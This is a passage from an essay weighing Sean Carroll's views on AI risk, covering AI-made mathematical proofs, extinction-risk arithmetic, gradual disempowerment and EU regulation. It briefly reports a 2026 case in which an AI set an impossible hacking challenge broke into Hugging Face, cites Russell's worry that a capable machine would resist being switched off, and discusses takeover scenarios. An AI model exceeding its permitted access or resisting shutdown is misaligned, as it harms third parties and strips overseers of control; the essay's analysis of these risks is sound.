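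On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis made with Claude. Three years earlier, GPT-4 had told Carroll that the product of two integers was merely unlikely to be prime. Alpöge's proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no paper for people to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified the code the next day, and their announcement, quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), expresses "full confidence" in the proof. Within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according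 to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Some of this fits Carroll's view. The question was fixed in advance, a computer could check the answer, and Alpöge had guided Claude for months. Torres also cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. That sounds like a vast recombination of existing ideas. But many of the best mathematicians had known those ideas for decades without finding the proof. *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

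Nobody can yet say how much of the thinking is new, because people have to understand the proof first. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers, told Golden that he did not understand it yet. Aaronson, a computer scientist, expects mathematicians to take years to extract the ideas and rebuild them in their own terms.

Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of another famous conjecture, VP≠VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that it concerns two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Circuits that only add and multiply can compute the determinant in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the grid's size. The conjecture is that no such circuits can compute the permanent that efficiently. A proof has to cover every possible circuit, so a program could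 not prove the conjecture by trying circuits one at a time, and the comparison with a game too big for people to search fits less well.

The pace is also hard to reconcile with a settled boundary. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao and OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, discussed AI in mathematics at an event in Los Angeles. OpenAI's summary (2026) mentions literature searches, writing code, attempts at proofs and the long tail of lesser problems. By October OpenAI had released a batch of 722 mathematics papers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that about 45 percent came with Lean code, and that three of those without it have been retracted because of a sign error.

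### A problem that was not quite well-formed

The best evidence for Carroll's distinction comes from his own field. In 1954, Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that now describes every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists use it with well-tested approximations, but nobody had shown that the exact theory makes mathematical sense. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof that such a theory exists. This is the first step of a Millennium Prize problem, which also requires a proof that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

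4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on a physicist's blog, explains why this problem looked like a poor target for AI. Specialists disagreed about which assumptions were acceptable, so solving it also meant persuading people that a given approach counted as a solution. The blogger had not expected AI to solve it so soon, and conceded that this was probably a mistake.

OpenAI gave the proof to a committee chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. The committee explains in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but people still have to judge "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's first formal theorem was a bit too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to devise stronger tests, which the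 proof passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work.

So the AI did the construction, and physicists worked out what would count as success. Volunteers could check the Riemann proof in a day because Lean's library already contained an agreed statement of the hypothesis. The difference between problems with an agreed standard of success and problems where the standard is disputed is close to the one Carroll drew in June, though AI got further on the second kind than he might have expected.

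In Carroll's November *AMA* (2026), three listeners asked about Yang–Mills, and one wanted to know how much the result matters, apart from how OpenAI communicated it. It probably changes little for everyday physics, since the approximations already worked. Its value is that it gives people a firmer basis for thinking about the theory, but they can use it only once they understand the proof. OpenAI calls its manuscripts "raw research data". In the October *AMA* (2026), a listener had asked what happens to understanding if AI settles deep questions with proofs nobody can follow. Another raised the same worry about physics in the December *AMA* (2026), and asked whether truths beyond human understanding would count as human knowledge.

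Raju told Kagan-Kans that AI had more or less hit the "ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do". He is not planning a second version of his test, because open research has no answer key. Carroll may still be right that AI struggles with new ways of thinking, and nobody has a comparable test for that ability. But he was describing his experience with the models available by June, before AI solved Raju's problems.

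### Being outwitted

Carroll complained that the outwitting scenario leaves out what it would mean for an AI to have motivation, goals, values or planning. He said he had heard no reason to think the scenario made sense, though he did not call it impossible. This is a fair reply to people who say only that AI will be unimaginably smart. Being good at mathematics does not give a system a reason to want anything, and neither would a high score on some imagined scale of intelligence.

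Bostrom and Yudkowsky have an answer, however. For them, steering reliably towards an outcome is enough, and a person can supply the goal. 4 gravitons mentions a 2026 case in which an impossible hacking challenge led an AI to break into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Someone set the task, and the AI looked for an unintended way to complete it.

Hacking is also the kind of problem that Carroll expects computers to master. The aim is clear, there are more possibilities than a person can search, and an attempt either works or fails. His reason for not being surprised by the mathematics is therefore also a reason to expect AI to be very good at hacking. In the invented profiles, hacking could be one of the abilities on which an AI scores 30.

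Taking control from humanity would be a different sort of problem. It would require a long series of actions among people who notice, adapt and fight back, with no program to check each step and few chances to start again. If AI stays much weaker at problems like that, this unevenness could protect people even from a system that is far better than they are at mathematics and computer security. This is the most useful conclusion Carroll could draw from his argument, but it is a prediction about particular abilities. It needs evidence from long, messy tasks, because the number of dimensions intelligence has cannot settle it.

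## 2023 to 2026: which dangers Carroll puts first

In 2023 Carroll expected AI to change society at least as much as smartphones have, and perhaps as much as electricity did. He worries most about people using it carelessly or maliciously, but when he discusses threats to civilisation, he names nuclear weapons and engineered disease before AI.

### Harms that already exist

Carroll's 2023 list of dangers began with misinformation and fakery, followed by decisions that organisations were starting to leave to software, such as whether somebody is ill or should get parole, a job or health insurance. He said the systems were usually pretty good but made mistakes, and that nobody had to invent a scenario to see the problem. Even a small error rate matters when software makes many decisions. If an insurer's software processes a million claims a year and gets 98 percent right, it still gets 20,000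 wrong. If the errors share a cause, they may repeatedly affect the same kind of person.

Carroll gave an example of deliberate misuse on Mindscape's *AMA November 2025*. Elon Musk had released Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by the language model Grok. By Carroll's account, Grok copied much of it from Wikipedia and added racist material and conspiracy theories, because people can tune a model to do that. He used this to argue that people control AI more than it controls them. That is a fair point against the idea of a machine with a will of its own, but the example also shows how much influence the owner of a widely used model can have.

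### A tiny chance on both sides

In reply to the tiny-chance argument, Carroll said that AI might also save humanity from other threats. Whether AI would lower the overall risk depends on how much danger it removes and how much it adds. Suppose that humanity has a 1 percent chance of dying out over the next century without advanced AI, and that AI cuts this to 0.8 percent by helping to prevent pandemics and wars but adds a risk of its own. The table gives invented cases, in percent, ignoring the tiny overlap between the risks.

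| Case | Other risks | AI's own risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| AI soon, low danger | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| AI soon, higher danger | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| AI ten years later, made safer | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.84 |

AI lowers the overall risk of extinction under the low estimate and raises it under the higher one. The break-even point is a 0.2 percent risk from AI itself. Carroll's reply therefore works only against people who think the danger from AI is small. It won't persuade someone who puts that danger at 10 percent, because AI could not offset a risk that large even by removing every other one.

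The last row shows why the reply is a poor argument against going slowly. A ten-year delay leaves the other risks at their old level for a tenth of the century, which adds 0.02 points. If extinction is the only concern, the delay is worthwhile if engineers use it to lower AI's own risk by more than 0.02 points. In 2025 Carroll asked whether people would want to delay a machine that might cure cancer, fix politics and bring great prosperity. The table omits the harm of delaying those benefits, such as deaths from cancer, because it counts only extinction. How much weight that harm deserves depends on how likely the benefits are and how much sooner they would come without the delay.

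*AI Risk Is Not a Pascal's Wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an older argument of this kind, Blaise Pascal's claim that even a small chance of eternal bliss is reason enough to believe in God. The post objects that many religions promise bliss to their own believers and punishment to everyone else, so the wager gives no reason to choose one of them. Carroll replies to the tiny-chance argument in the same way, by setting one imaginable outcome against another. His reply is strongest when nobody has evidence about which outcome is more likely. People do have some evidence about AI, including tests of how models behave, so they can do better than treating the two outcomes as equally likely.

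A one-in-a-thousand chance also isn't very small by ordinary standards. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, another post on the forum, points out that people routinely insure themselves or take precautions against risks of one in a million. Suspicion is more reasonable when somebody multiplies a vanishingly small probability by an enormous benefit.

The size of the danger alone does not settle what anyone should do about it, because a policy might do nothing to reduce even a very high risk. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, also on the forum, argues that the probability of making a difference is what matters. In the table, waiting and making AI safer lowers the total from 0.90 to 0.84 percent, and people should compare that reduction of 0.06 percentage points with the downsides of waiting.

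### "Artificial stupidity"

In November 2025 a listener asked Carroll about a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, signed by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, among others. On Mindscape, Carroll said he had mixed feelings at best and called the proposal "good intentions aimed in the completely wrong direction". He was worried about "artificial stupidity", meaning that people would give AI responsibility for crucial things it could not be trusted with and take humans out of the loop. He blamed the rush to make money. He compared the fear of superintelligence to fearing that a nuclear weapon will turn you into a lizard person if you stand next to it, when the weapon is dangerous for another reason.

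He still held this view in June 2026. On Mindscape, he said it was perfectly plausible that people would put AI in everything and then be unable to control it, and that this was already happening. He could imagine planes crashing, people losing their bank accounts, and companies failing because they had replaced staff with AI that couldn't do the work. But he saw "no possible way" for any of this to eliminate humanity, and he thought people should worry first about nuclear weapons and "even worse biological worries".

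Later in the episode another listener asked whether AI, natural stupidity or something else was the most likely cause of human extinction. Carroll thought natural stupidity could be a bigger threat than AI, though he did not find extinction realistic in any scenario. He wanted people to pay more attention to disasters that might kill millions or billions, or push billions into deep poverty. His example of stupidity was the American decision to abandon an agreement that he thought had been working well to keep Iran from developing nuclear weapons. He also mentioned engineered pandemics, and climate change, which he expects to cause enormous suffering but not extinction.

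This answer makes it less important whether the risk from AI is existential. If AI could contribute to a disaster that killed a hundred million people, governments would have ample reason for strict precautions even if humanity was certain to survive. Carroll's standard for nuclear weapons and pandemics would justify those precautions.

His ranking also treats AI as a separate danger, although it could worsen the dangers ranked above it. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An unreliable machine in control of that decision could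 start a nuclear war by mistake.

In September 2024, a listener asked Carroll whether the reasoning about small existential risks changes when there are several of them. It does if one risk affects the others. If AI raised the other risks in the table from 1 to 1.1 percent instead of lowering them, it would make extinction more likely even if people never lost control of it. AI may also help people design vaccines or detect an outbreak early, so its net effect could be to raise or lower the risk. But someone who fears engineered pandemics more than AI has a reason to care what people can learn about biology from AI.

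### When delegation goes well

In Carroll's examples, people hand a task to AI, it does the task badly, and they find out. Such failures tend to be self-limiting. For example, a company that fires too many people loses money, and its rivals can learn from the mistake. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that would grow as AI got better at the work.

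Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that institutions serve people partly because institutions need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People can therefore defend their interests by refusing to cooperate as well as by voting. If AI can fill these roles better and more cheaply, a firm or government that keeps relying on people will fall behind its competitors. Each replacement may be sensible on its own, but together they take away people's bargaining power. The losses reinforce one another, because those who gain economic power can use it to shape politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence without any AI staging a coup.

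Carroll's objection to the outwitting scenario is a weak argument against a gradual loss of control. In 2025 he mocked the idea that an AI could talk people out of unplugging it, arguing that clever people cannot simply convince everyone else of whatever they believe. In a gradual loss of control, the AI would not have to convince anybody. People would keep it running because they were making money from it or could no longer manage without it.

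Carroll has a related worry about democracy. When a listener asked about the Canadian constitution in June 2026, he said that no constitution can protect a democracy whose people no longer want one, because it always depends on the people who serve as legislators and judges. Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen if institutions no longer depended on people at all. Carroll also thought that enormous wealth was concentrating power in too few hands.

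Their scenario requires AI to become better than people at most of the work that gives them bargaining power. Carroll expects AI's abilities to stay uneven, which is a reason to doubt this. Voters would also have time to respond, for example by taxing AI companies heavily or reserving some offices for humans. A slow change is easier to correct than a sudden one if people recognise it while they can still act. The danger is that no single step looks bad enough to stop, and reversing many steps together may be too expensive.

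Humanity could also lose its influence without dying out. Kulveit and colleagues count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, as Bostrom would, but it falls outside Carroll's definition as long as people survive. He could therefore accept their whole scenario and still say that delegation is not an existential risk. His examples of crashed planes and failed companies do not show whether he thinks the scenario could happen, which is the more important question.

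### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

Carroll said in 2025 that framing worries about AI in terms of superintelligence was doing more harm than good. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on security specialist Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, is harsher. It warns that a dogmatic longtermist, someone who puts the far future first, would willingly sacrifice the well-being of people today to prevent a prophesied extinction. For example, people might hear so much about extinction that they stop caring about biased hiring software.

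Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. People remained much more worried about the immediate harms than about extinction.

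This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fearing extinction more means worrying less about everything else. It is weaker evidence about legislatures and funders, whose time and money are limited. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also less exposure than years of public argument. Still, anyone who claims that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms now needs to show where this happens.

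### Rules for hiring software and rules for control

At the end of the 2023 episode, Carroll argued for putting present harms first because, if people regulate those risks carefully, "we will handle the existential risks". He then said, more cautiously, that extinction would become much less likely because people would get better at regulating and controlling AI.

The European Union's AI Act covers both kinds of risk. It classes software as high-risk if employers use it to choose between job applicants, insurers use it to set prices for life or health cover, or police use it to estimate whether someone will reoffend. These uses closely resemble Carroll's examples. The software's makers must check the quality of their data, keep records, and design the system so that a person can oversee it and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

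Some of this would also help with more dangerous systems. Inspectors who learn to test hiring software will be better prepared to test other AI, and any system should have a stop button. But Russell worried that a capable machine would have a reason to keep people from switching it off. Software that ranks job applicants can't do that, so testing its stop button doesn't show whether a more capable system would resist.

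The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025. Their developers must look for serious risks, reduce them, and report serious incidents. A code of practice published by the European Commission in July 2025 explains how developers can comply. It lists loss of human control as one of four risks they should assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A law that covered only hiring, insurance and policing would miss a model that its developer used internally to write code and run experiments. Experience with regulating those uses helps in regulating loss of control, as Carroll hoped, but loss of control still needs its own rules.

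Yudkowsky's point that there is no second try applies to those rules too. An insurer can correct its software after a mistake, but nobody could correct a rule after it had let an AI take over. This objection is strongest if nothing goes visibly wrong beforehand. But regulators can study smaller failures of control, such as the Hugging Face break-in. How much they learn will depend on whether more powerful systems fail in similar ways.

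Commercial pressure is another difficulty, and Carroll began the 2023 episode with an example. OpenAI's board had just dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Carroll said that nobody outside knew why the board had dismissed him, but that its members might have thought the company was moving too fast to be safe. By his account, the founders had set up OpenAI as a nonprofit partly because they feared the risks of AI, and its profit-making subsidiary had since grown until it took over everything. An insurer can check its software for errors and still sell insurance, but a developer that decides its next model is too dangerous to build gives up the product it hoped to sell. The developer therefore has a much stronger reason to resist the rule or persuade itself that the danger is small.
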